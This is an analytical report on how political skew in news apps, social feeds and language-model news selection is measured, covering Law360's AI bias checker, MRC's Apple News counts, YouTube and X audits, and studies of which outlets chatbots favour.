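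Benton (2025) argues in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* that even accurate political labels make opinion pieces less persuasive, because readers find it harder to change their minds when an argument is marked as the other side's. That seems plausible, and the L.A. Times could have tested it by showing readers the same columns with and without labels.

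### Law360's required bias check

Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, used an AI "bias indicator" on news reports before publication. The tool was voluntary until May 15, 2025, when the editor-in-chief, Anne Urda, told the union that AI tools were now mandatory for all stories. One required use was "applying a neutral voice to copy", according to Roush (2025) in *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool*.

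The order came after an executive accused the newsroom of bias in its coverage of the Trump administration, according to Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*. Beyond Search's *Lawyers Do What Lawyers Do* (2025) repeats a headline that the executive, Teresa Harmon, had cited, "DOGE officials arrive at SEC with unclear agenda". DOGE was the administration's cost-cutting office, and the SEC regulates American financial markets. If the officials hadn't explained their visit, the headline was accurate, and removing "unclear" would have made it less informative.

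The tool ran on an OpenAI model and looked for wording that implied systemic problems or an editorial judgement, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2025). This differs from measuring left or right slant. The stories it flagged included one about a federal judge's June 12 ruling against the administration. The standard of a "neutral voice" is hard to apply to court reporting, because judges often find firmly for one side.

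Staff objected to the tool's mistakes and to being required to use it. The New York City labour council (NYC CLC) says in *Tell Law360 That You Want To Read News Produced By Humans* that the checker often flagged quotations from sources and court filings as biased. If so, it treated other people's words as the newspaper's own claims. A reporter can't make a quotation more neutral without misquoting someone. On June 17, the union sent management a petition calling for the tool to be "completely voluntary". According to beSpacific's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*, more than 90% of the union's members had signed, and the union represented over 200 of the newsroom's 350 people.

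The union's account comes from one side of a labour dispute and gives no error rate for the tool. Law360 could have measured the error rate by having editors with different politics mark the same stories without seeing the tool's flags. It could also have swapped the names of the Trump and Biden administrations in reports of court defeats, to see whether the tool flagged the same words in both versions.

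## Political skew in news apps and feeds

The usual way to test whether a news app leans left or right is to count its stories by their outlets' political ratings. The count alone can't show whether a feed is skewed, because a feed is skewed only relative to some other mix of stories, and people who argue about a feed often compare it with different mixes.

### Four baselines for the same feed

Suppose a news app has 1,000 stories to choose from in a week, with 500 from left-leaning outlets, 300 from centrist ones and 200 from right-leaning ones. It shows 100 top stories, of which 50 come from left-leaning outlets, 30 from centrist ones and 20 from right-leaning ones. The country's readers spend 35% of their reading time on left-leaning outlets, 25% on centrist ones and 40% on right-leaning ones. Fact-checkers find that 80% of the stories from left-leaning and centrist outlets meet their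 standard, compared with 40% of those from right-leaning outlets.

| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | Tilts left |
| Share of available articles | 50% | 30% | 20% | Balanced |
| Audience share | 35% | 25% | 40% | Tilts left |
| Availability weighted by reliability | 56% | 33% | 11% | Tilts right |

The last row includes only the 400 left, 240 centre and 80 right stories that meet the fact-checkers' standard. If 40% of the left-leaning outlets' stories and 80% of the right-leaning outlets' stories had met it, the row would be 33% left, 40% centre and 27% right, and the feed would still tilt left.

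An equal-shares baseline requires only the labels, and it suits an app that promises every side of a story. But the target depends on the number of categories. AllSides has five (left, lean left, centre, lean right and right), so equal shares would give left-leaning outlets 40% of the feed, instead of the third they would get with three categories. This baseline also gives a viewpoint with two small outlets as much space as one with fifty.

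The share of available articles is the best baseline for judging a ranking system because it shows what the system changed, but it doesn't show whether the supply was fair. Publishers can raise their share by publishing more, and an app that chooses its publishers partly sets its own baseline.

Audience share appeals as a standard to people who think a national news app should reflect what the nation reads. However, what people have read depends partly on what earlier feeds showed them, and a popular story isn't necessarily important or true.

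Weighting by reliability comes closest to what good editors do, since few people would call a newspaper biased for leaving out a hoax. But it is hard to agree on who should judge reliability. Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings roughly match which outlets American Democrats trust, but not which ones Republicans trust, so many Republicans would reject a baseline built on them. A low score for a whole outlet also counts against its accurate stories.

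### The Apple News count

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative American group that campaigns against what it sees as left-wing bias in the media, has measured Apple News against something close to the equal-shares baseline. It began recording the app's top 20 stories each morning in early November 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). In January, its staff opened the app at 8:30 or 10:30 a.m., according to AppleInsider's *FTC uses selective Apple News study*. They classified each story by its outlet's AllSides rating.

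The January figures below come from Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*, and the February figures from NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*. NewsBusters is MRC's own website. *60 to 1* (Moon, 2026), published there in November, gives the totals for a full year. Except in January, the centre column is the total minus the left and right counts.

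| MRC's counts | Rated stories | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple News, January 2026 | 620 | 440 (71%) | 180 (29%) | 0 |
| Apple News, February 2026 | 530 | 400 (75%) | 122 (23%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Apple News, one year | 6,849 | 4,832 (71%) | 1,936 (28%) | 81 (1%) |
| Google News, one year | 6,317 | 4,283 (68%) | 1,795 (28%) | 239 (4%) |

A ratio of 60 to 1 over thousands of stories can't be due to chance, but critics have questioned the ratings, the timing and the choice of baseline.

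Semafor's *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure* objects that MRC counted the Wall Street Journal as centrist, although Apple features a lot of its right-leaning opinion content. MRC was using AllSides' rating of the paper as centre. Wakerell-Cruz's *Apple News prioritizes left-wing outlets, shuts out conservatives* reports that the app's top stories in January included 54 from the Journal. Counting all of them as right-leaning would raise the right's share from zero to 9%, but there would still be eight left-leaning stories for each right-leaning one.

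The ratings also apply to whole outlets rather than individual stories. MRC described the Associated Press as "leftist", according to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), so an AP report on a storm counts towards the left's total. The figures are therefore much better evidence of which outlets Apple features than of how far its stories lean politically.

MRC's morning checks could miss right-leaning stories that appear later in the day. AppleInsider found a Fox News story from about 5 p.m. in the app's featured section and reports that Apple's editors also featured right-leaning outlets during the period MRC studied. In *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling*, Gilman (2026) looked at the top stories on two days in March and saw Fox News on one of them. Gilman found no clear pattern, but two days are too few to reveal one. Counting at random times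 of day for a month would show how much MRC's timing matters.

AppleInsider also points out that some outlets MRC looked for, including Breitbart, don't publish on Apple News, and that the service's publishers are mostly centrist or left-leaning. This implies that the baseline should be right-leaning outlets' share of the articles available on the service, but nobody in the dispute has published that share. To explain the one-year count, it would have to be only about one in 85. That seems unlikely, since Fox News, the New York Post and the Daily Mail all publish there.

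AppleInsider suggests that Apple avoids right-leaning outlets' stories because many were inflammatory or contradicted reality. For reliability to explain the skew, the gap between outlets would have to be large. If right-leaning outlets supplied 20% of the articles, a baseline of 1% would mean counting each of their articles as about one-twentieth of anyone else's.

Some general news apps evidently feature right-leaning outlets more often than Apple News does, though the comparison is rough. NewsBusters' *Special Report* gives MRC's counts of stories from right-leaning outlets for March: 12 on Google News, 58 on Microsoft's MSN and 70 on Yahoo News. If MRC checked 20 stories a day on each app, these outlets had about 9% of the stories on MSN and 11% on Yahoo, while their share on Apple News was below 1%.

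These figures are good evidence that right-leaning outlets are scarce in Apple's morning top stories on any plausible baseline. It is still unknown how scarce they are relative to what is available on Apple News, which Apple partly controls. When MRC applied to add two of its publications, Apple replied that it was "no longer accepting unsolicited applications", according to NewsBusters' *‘Deceptive Trade’?* (2026). In Britain, the Daily Mail's publisher spent years trying to get the paper onto the service. Press Gazette's *Daily Mail arbitrarily stopped from joining Apple News* reports that Apple told the publisher in 2023 that it was admitting no new publishers, and later that it was admitting only smaller ones. Neither case proves a political motive, but using the outlets available on Apple News as the baseline would mean treating both refusals as neutral.

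### Editors or algorithm?

Apple News combines stories chosen by staff editors with stories chosen by software. The editors chose most of the top stories that MRC counted, and MRC blames them for the skew it reports. If the selection is biased, the cause is probably human judgement, so retraining a recommender wouldn't fix it.

*Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2020) compared, over two months, Apple News's Top Stories, which editors picked, with its Trending Stories, which an algorithm picked. The editors used a wider and more even range of sources and chose more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment. The researchers found little personalisation even in Trending Stories, but the app has changed since then, so the audit can't show how today's feed works.

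Apple now uses people's activity in the app to tailor features to their interests. For its personalised newsletters, editors pick the stories, and AI on the reader's device groups the reader with thousands of others who have similar interests, according to Apple's privacy notice. The software therefore chooses only among the editors' selections and can't add an outlet that they never pick.

Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator, asked Apple in February to explain the roles of editors and algorithms and to provide its own data on outlets' political leanings. Her letter also quoted the director of AllSides' media ratings, who was "not surprised at all" by MRC's results. Public answers to her questions are hard to find.

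Apple has publicly defended the app by saying that it carries more than 3,000 publications and that users can follow or block specific ones. Semafor similarly notes that the app looks different to each user and offers many conservative outlets to follow. In December, AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) argued that MRC misunderstands the service and that its research methods create the imbalance it complains about.

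Personalisation is a good reason not to treat MRC's count as every user's whole feed, but it is a weaker defence of the top stories. NewsBusters reports that stories from a blocked outlet still appear if Apple's editors select them. If so, a reader can add conservative outlets elsewhere in the app but can fully opt out of the editors' choices only with a setting that AppleInsider describes, which removes everything from outlets the reader doesn't follow.

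### Can a tilted feed break the law?

MRC's January count soon reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple's chief executive on February 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026). Ferguson urged Apple to check that its choice of articles was consistent with its terms of service and its promises to consumers.

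An FTC press release sets out three ways in which favouring news based on its politics might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. The favouritism could conflict with the app's terms of service. It could be so contrary to what consumers reasonably expect that the company should have disclosed it. Or it could cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson accepts that the FTC is "not the speech police" and can't order Apple to follow an ideology.

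Gilman, a legal scholar, finds little to support any of these grounds. Apple's terms don't promise political balance or even accuracy, and choosing stories is the service a news app provides. Gilman also notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected editorial choices, most recently in a 2024 case about social media platforms. A fraud case would be possible if Apple had broken specific promises in its advertising, but the letter doesn't identify any such promises.

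The argument about consumers' expectations also requires evidence of what mix of outlets an ordinary user expects, and whether that user knows that editors choose the top stories. FKKS's *FTC warns Apple*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the app features Fox News and lets users choose their outlets, both of which would make it harder to prove that Apple had misled anyone.

In March, MRC's president, David Bozell, told the FTC that Apple had misled consumers by claiming that they could block outlets. This complaint is narrower than one about political skew and would be easier to test. Anyone with an iPhone can block a newspaper and see whether its stories still appear, without deciding what a balanced feed would look like. Bozell also alleged that Apple gives its own app an unfair advantage by installing it on every iPhone.

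The February letter seems to have had little lasting effect on the feed. On February 13, two days after the letter, MRC recorded its first right-leaning story in 100 days. That may have been a response to the pressure, but the share of right-leaning stories had fallen again by March. Bozell wrote to the FTC again at the end of November to ask for a further investigation, according to Cornelio (2026) in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*.

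Napoli (2026), in *Considering the Federal Trade Commission’s Double Standard on Media Bias*, accuses the agency of hypocrisy for relying on MRC's research while investigating NewsGuard and Media Matters, two organisations that have criticised conservative outlets. This is a serious objection to how the FTC chooses its cases, but it isn't evidence that MRC miscounted.

### YouTube during the French election

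Academic audits usually describe their methods in more detail than MRC does, but they can still lack a baseline. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) studied the French national news section of YouTube from January 17 to April 10, 2022, the day of the presidential election's first round. It used automated browsers with no viewing history so that the results wouldn't depend on any viewer's past choices.

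In each of more than 12,000 sessions, the browser played a random video from the news section for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations. They hand-labelled the 1,000 most frequently recommended sources, which accounted for about 90% of the recommendations.

| Recommendations | First video | Fifth video |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 |
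| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators, including politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 |

In Figeac and colleagues' comparison of established news outlets with YouTube creators, the established outlets had about 80% of recommendations at the first video and 70% at the fifth. These figures don't clearly support the study's conclusion that YouTube favours its own creators over established journalism from the start. The evidence for a gradual shift towards those creators is stronger.

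The political results are more lopsided. The researchers labelled politicians' channels by party and counted 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right. The moderate left, centre and moderate right together received 1,415. These totals can't all be right, since they add up to nearly twice the 303,000 or so recommendations the paper reports for all YouTube creators, including politicians. Its statistical models use about 88,000 far-left and 15,000 far-right recommendations. With either set of figures, moderate politicians received no more than about 1% of the recommendations.

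The skew is very large when measured against a baseline of equal shares, but Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare it with the supply of videos. This matters because a politician who posts every day will fill more of almost any feed than a rival who posts once a month. Only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre were among the 1,000 most recommended sources. Moderates with smaller channels would have gone unlabelled, so the true moderate share may be somewhat higher.

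A list of every video French politicians posted during those months, with view counts, would help show whether YouTube amplified the extremes or just reflected the effort they put into YouTube.

### Twitter and X

Twitter, now called X, gave researchers a more convenient baseline because its users could choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. The chronological feed was roughly what was available to a user, so comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm changed.

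In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) compared these feeds during the 2022 American midterm elections. They created 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Over the following weeks, the accounts automatically followed more people, chosen from Twitter's suggestions or from posts shared by accounts they already followed. The accounts never liked, clicked or posted anything.

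Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left five that mostly followed left-leaning people, five that mostly followed right-leaning people and eight neutral ones. Twice a day from November 2 to 25, the researchers saved the first 50 in each account's two feeds, for a total of 90,544 posts.

| What the accounts saw | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by politicians, all accounts | 2.9% | 5.4% |
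| Posts about the election, left-leaning accounts | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Average slant of linked sites, neutral accounts | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Average slant of linked sites, right-leaning accounts | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Visits showing an election rumour, right-leaning accounts | 14% | 28% |

The slant of linked sites is scored from −10 for extreme left to 10 for extreme right. These averages are based on fewer links than the number of posts suggests, because the algorithm showed far fewer posts with links. For right-leaning accounts, the number of such posts fell from 2,394 to 270.

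The researchers also scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on whose posts the author shared. The ranking algorithm moved the average score to the right by 0.12. Following mostly right-leaning instead of mostly left-leaning people moved it by 1.54, nearly 13 times as much.

Even that small shift may have more than one cause. Authors who don't engage with political accounts score zero, so showing left-leaning accounts less election content would move their feeds' average score towards the centre without promoting anyone on the right. This can't explain the shift for neutral and right-leaning accounts, whose feeds moved further from the centre.

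Evidence from other years is consistent with this. Duskin and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Twitter's own researchers, which found in a randomised experiment that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and outlets overall. They also describe an audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) during the 2024 presidential election, which found a small rightward skew in the feeds of accounts that followed nobody. The audit again found that the accounts a user follows have a large effect.

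The agreement makes a modest rightward tilt fairly believable for those years. X may rank posts differently now, because the company can change its algorithm at any time.

### Skew for everyone and skew for one reader

A feed can tilt the same way for every reader, or differently depending on what each reader has clicked. Suppose a new account on a news app sees 60% left-leaning stories. After a month, a reader who clicks left-leaning stories sees 80%, and one who clicks right-leaning stories sees 40%. If the baseline is 50%, every reader starts with a tilt of ten points to the left, and personalisation moves each feed 20 points towards the side the reader clicks. An audit would miss the effect of personalisation if it used only new accounts, or if it averaged the two readers, because their average is still 60%.

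The YouTube audit found that far-left and far-right channels were already prominent at the first video, before YouTube had any data on the viewer. Watching a far-left video then multiplied the odds of another far-left recommendation by about seven, and watching a far-right one multiplied the odds of another far-right recommendation by about 14. Still, far-left and far-right channels became only slightly more prominent overall across the five videos.

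In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of personalisation by giving their recommender a balanced supply of 40,000 American political articles, 8,000 from each of AllSides' five categories. Any tilt in a reader's list therefore came from the recommender's response to that reader. The experiment ran in late 2021.

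The 102 participants first answered questions about 11 topics, such as guns and taxes. Each then voted up or down on 30 articles, and the recommender updated after every vote. It ranked articles by

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the reader's stated interests and politics

All participants could vote, and half also had sliders that showed what the recommender had inferred about them and let them ask for more articles on a topic or from a different political position.

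The recommender's starting lists leaned left before anyone had voted. On a scale from −2 (strongly liberal) to 2 (strongly conservative), they averaged about −0.7, even though the participants included 47 Republicans and only 35 Democrats. The recommender had estimated participants' politics from whether they agreed with statements such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today", and some Republicans may have agreed with several of these. This suggests that the wording of a questionnaire, like the choice of articles, can skew a feed.

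The sliders made lists less extreme on average. Extremeness, the distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 2, fell by 0.20 for people with sliders and by 0.08 for those without. Among people with sliders, it fell by about 0.4 for those whose lists had started in the middle or most extreme third, and rose slightly for those whose lists had started in the least extreme third. The groups were so small that most of these differences would not pass the stricter statistical test the researchers also applied.

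Moving towards the centre didn't give people a wider range of views. Liu and colleagues measured diversity with

diversity = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

where each p is the share of articles from one political category. A list split equally among the five scores 1, a list split between two scores 0.43, and a list from one category scores 0, even if that category is the centre. Diversity fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, and both declines passed the stricter test.

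Letting users customise a feed, as Apple does, may therefore help them avoid a tilt they dislike without exposing them to more viewpoints. Many people may not notice the difference. The participants without sliders generally agreed that they had seen diverse political views, but they agreed much less after the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' ratings.

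## Which news outlets language models choose

A chatbot that answers questions about the news usually searches the web, picks a few of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them. Its language model therefore does some of the selecting that Apple's editors do when they choose an app's top stories. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 13% of American adults said they got news from chatbots, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

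Arguments about whether these chatbots are politically biased often conflate the opinions a model states, the outlets it picks when it can see who published each story, and the content it picks when it can't. A model could agree with left-wing statements in a quiz and still cite mostly right-leaning newspapers because those were what its search returned.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so over half of the answers must have failed for some other reason, but the combined 90% figure doesn't show whether they took a side or cited poor sources.

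Stated opinions are the easiest of the three to test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which researchers gave quizzes that place people on a partisan scale to seven chatbots, two of them overtly political. It notes that chatbots have historically leaned liberal. Such quizzes share some weaknesses with the political compass test that Feng and colleagues used, and they don't require a model to choose news.

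### The same story under different names

The most detailed test of outlet preferences is *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026). A preference here means only a consistent pattern in what a model picks. The researchers showed twelve models two short stories about the same event, each with an outlet's name attached, and asked which one the model would publish "based on journalistic standards".

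They had ChatGPT write 25 pairs of stories on subjects such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain. The two stories in a pair had different headlines and wording but much the same substance. The names came from 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. The researchers compared every outlet with every other and controlled for the order of the stories, then calculated

preference percentage = 100 × times the model chose the outlet's story / comparisons involving that outlet

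If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50%. The standard deviation of the 60 scores shows how strongly a model favours some names over others. It would be about 29 percentage points for a model that always chose whichever outlet was higher in one fixed ranking.

The table shows this spread for each model. For the third column, the researchers asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards. For the fourth, they had the models choose between stories. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

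| Model | Parameters (billions) | Spread when comparing outlets | Spread when choosing stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 14.7 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Phi-4-Mini (Microsoft) | 3.8 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo (Mistral) | 12.2 | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Ministral-8B (Mistral) | 8.0 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
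| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8.0 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 1.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 7.6 | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (Alibaba) | 1.5 | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-Llama (DeepSeek) | 8.0 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen (DeepSeek) | 7.6 | 19.6 | 16.3 |

Most models followed a nearly fixed ranking when asked about the outlets alone. Their preferences usually weakened when they had stories to read, but remained large for most models. Models with strong preferences also tended to rank the outlets similarly.

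A model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between stories it favoured sources with more followers. An audit that only asks a model which outlets it prefers could therefore get the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues conclude that preferences are stronger in larger models, perhaps because they can absorb more about outlets' reputations from their training text. The Llama and Qwen results fit this well, but the smaller Mistral model had a stronger preference than the larger one. Size also can't explain the gap between DeepSeek-Llama and Llama 3.1 8B. Developers built both from the same base model but then trained them further in different ways, so later training evidently matters too.

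Newer models have superseded all twelve, and even the largest open models in the table are small compared with those behind commercial chatbots. If preferences grow with model size, current chatbots may have stronger preferences, but that can't be safely inferred from models this small.

### Swapping the labels

Real articles differ in quality as well as politics, so a model that usually picks the New York Times over Fox News may be responding to the articles rather than to the outlets' names. To separate the two explanations, Khan and colleagues had models pick one of three articles about each of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, one article came from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. In different runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them or swapped them between articles.

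Suppose a model chooses between an article from the left-leaning Courier and one from the right-leaning Gazette on each of 100 events. With the correct names attached, it picks the Courier's article 70 times. When the researchers swap the names, it picks those same articles, now labelled "Gazette", only 40 times. The text hasn't changed, so the 30-point drop must come from the name. If the effects of content and name simply add up, then

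50 + content + name = 70

50 + content − name = 40

Solving these gives the Courier a 5-point advantage from the content of its articles and a 15-point advantage from its name.

Hiding outlets' names is a less reliable way to remove their effect, because the text may still reveal the outlet, as Baly and colleagues found with BERT. Swapping them has a related weakness, because an article that mentions its own newspaper or has its recognisable style will contradict the new label. This probably makes the name's effect look smaller than it is.

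Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models chose more evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, regardless of which outlet was named.

The models tended to pass over articles from right-leaning outlets partly because of their content, and the outlets' names widened the gap. The effect of content is hard to interpret. The instructions were to choose a "well-written, informative, and unbiased" article, and the models may have rejected an article for its politics, its loaded wording or its lack of detail. Having editors with different politics rate the same articles without seeing the names would help show whether the models' choices were reasonable.

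Earlier reports found that language models recommend left-leaning news, but these results suggest that some of that pattern may have been a preference for certain newspapers' names rather than for left-leaning content. The remedy would then differ, because a newsroom can easily hide a newspaper's name from a model but can't hide an article's content.

### Telling a model to ignore the source

Asking the models to be fair did little to change their choices in the AllSides test and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. In one version of the test, Khan and colleagues added the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and told the models to consider only whether the article gave a well-rounded view and supported its claims with evidence.

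Instructions had more effect in another part of the study, in which models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. When told to focus on price, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to focus on delivery time, it picked the fastest 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

One likely reason for the difference is that the shopping instructions gave the model something to look for in the listings, while the news instruction told it to ignore a name that was still in the prompt. A model may also be unable to reliably detect how much a name affected its choice.

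The experiment tested only one wording of the instruction, so a better one might work. But when a task doesn't require the outlets' names, hiding them avoids the problem. For example, a newspaper that uses a model to choose the best-written of five agency reports could remove the agencies' names first and restore them afterwards.

### Where the preference comes from

Models may have learned to associate certain outlets with good journalism because the two often appear together in training text. To test this, Khan and colleagues searched ten large text collections of the kind developers use to train language models and counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards".

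How often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase didn't explain its ranking. Fox News appeared near it more often than CNN or the BBC, but it ranked low and they ranked high. This is unsurprising, because an article accusing a channel of abandoning journalistic standards counts the same as one praising it for upholding them. The researchers also couldn't examine the models' actual training data, which are not public.

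The result rules out only the simplest version of the theory. A better test would classify each mention as praise or criticism before counting it. The preference could also come from later training, in which human raters or other models score a chatbot's answers and might reward it for citing famous newspapers.

### Three models against Google News

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested three models that could search the web: OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a more realistic test than giving a chatbot one article from each side. The companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

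Every evening from May 15 to 21, 2025, the researchers asked each model for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war, American tariffs and the Polish presidential election. They ran the same searches on Google News.

| System | Articles returned | Different websites in total | Average number of websites per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
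| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many articles as Google News but from far fewer websites. Its articles were also spread less evenly across those websites. Gemini's shortfall per topic was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of Google's extra outlets may have republished the same agency report, so a shorter list isn't necessarily worse. Minici and colleagues checked the outlets' reliability in two ways. By Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings, GPT-4o-Mini's outlets were more reliable than Google's, and Claude's were slightly less reliable. By a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models, including Claude, chose more reliable outlets than Google News did.

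The models also returned different kinds of website. Claude showed more official and campaigning sources, including the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. A government's own statement can help readers check a newspaper's account, but it can also take the place of independent reporting.

The researchers compiled a list of 68 outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. That is consistent with commercial favouritism, but partners may also have made their articles easier for OpenAI's software to find and read. The Guardian, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, was still among the outlets that the models showed less than Google News did.

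Claude and GPT-4o-Mini chose outlets that were, on average, politically further right than those on Google News. Gemini chose outlets slightly further left.

These patterns were fairly stable. The researchers repeated the audit with 16 descriptions of the reader, combining age, sex, wealth and left or right politics, and found no significant change. They also asked GPT-4o-Mini about ten topics ten times each and compared the links it returned. The typical overlap score was 0.8, the score two lists of nine links would get if they shared eight. The audit covered only English-language queries and no local news, so the models might behave differently with local stories or queries in other languages.

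### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies used different baselines, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Khan and colleagues found that models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, compared with an equal supply from each side. Minici and colleagues found that two of their three models moved to the right, compared with Google News, whose own mix may be far from equal. The Media Research Center, for instance, later counted many more top stories on Google News from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones.

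The outlets a chatbot cites also depend on which articles are available to it. Suppose its search tool finds 100 articles about an election and the chatbot cites 20.

| Share of articles from | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The chatbot's search results | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| The chatbot's citations | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The share of right-leaning articles is twice as high among the chatbot's citations as on Google News. The chatbot has also left out right-leaning articles that appeared in its own search results. An auditor would therefore report a shift to the right when comparing the citations with Google News, but a shift to the left when comparing them with the search results.

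Search results could differ from Google's for reasons unrelated to the model's preferences. Some publishers block AI companies' software from their sites, and others charge for access. If several large left-leaning newspapers did either, the articles available to the model would shift to the right before it chose any. Minici and colleagues could see only the final answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the search and how much from the model's choices.

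The two studies also had no models in common, and they used different rating bodies to decide which outlets were left or right. A direct comparison would require a record of every page that a chatbot's search returned and the pages it cited. The chatbot's developer could easily keep this record. Outsiders could approximate the comparison by giving a model a fixed set of search results, as Khan and colleagues did with the AllSides articles, but in the proportions that a real search returns.

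### Choosing content without seeing the author

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit when the models can't see who wrote them and can choose only by content. Two of the researchers also worked on the study, described earlier, in which models picked fewer Twitter posts by Black authors.

In each trial, a model received the text of 100 posts and picked ten. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of three models, three platforms and six instructions. In total, the models received 540,000 posts, including many repeats, and picked 54,000. The models were GPT-4o-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded.

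Among the Twitter posts, 17.9% came from authors the researchers classed as left-leaning and 43.4% from right-leaning ones. On average, left-leaning authors' share of the chosen posts was 9.0 percentage points higher and right-leaning authors' share 4.2 points lower. Right-leaning authors would still have about 39% of the chosen posts, compared with 27% for left-leaning ones, so the averages don't support Pagan and colleagues' claim that this inverts the platform's political make-up.

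The authors' politics are also uncertain, because two other language models inferred them from profiles and sample posts. 36.6% of the posts came from authors those two models couldn't classify. If the models identified left-wing authors mainly when those authors wrote about politics, a preference for political posts would look like a preference for left-wing authors.

The researchers found some support for this kind of indirect explanation. They trained software to predict which posts the language models would pick, and the author's politics contributed almost nothing to its predictions. The predictions depended much more on the post's topic and on how polarising and toxic it was. A model could therefore favour one side's authors without favouring their opinions, if that side writes more of the kinds of posts the model tends to pick.

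The political result depended heavily on the instructions. Left-leaning authors' share rose by about 16.7 points when the researchers asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate, but barely rose when they asked for posts likely to be popular. This fits the Amazon result, in which models responded well to a new goal. It doesn't help an editor much, though, because choosing the posts most likely to go viral is a different task from choosing the most informative ones.

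The "neutral" instruction, "Rank these posts," produced the second-strongest preference for polarising content, after the instruction that asked for debate. A model's own tendencies still affect the ranking when the prompt gives no goal, and they may affect it more. A newsroom would do better to state what a good selection is and then test the results.

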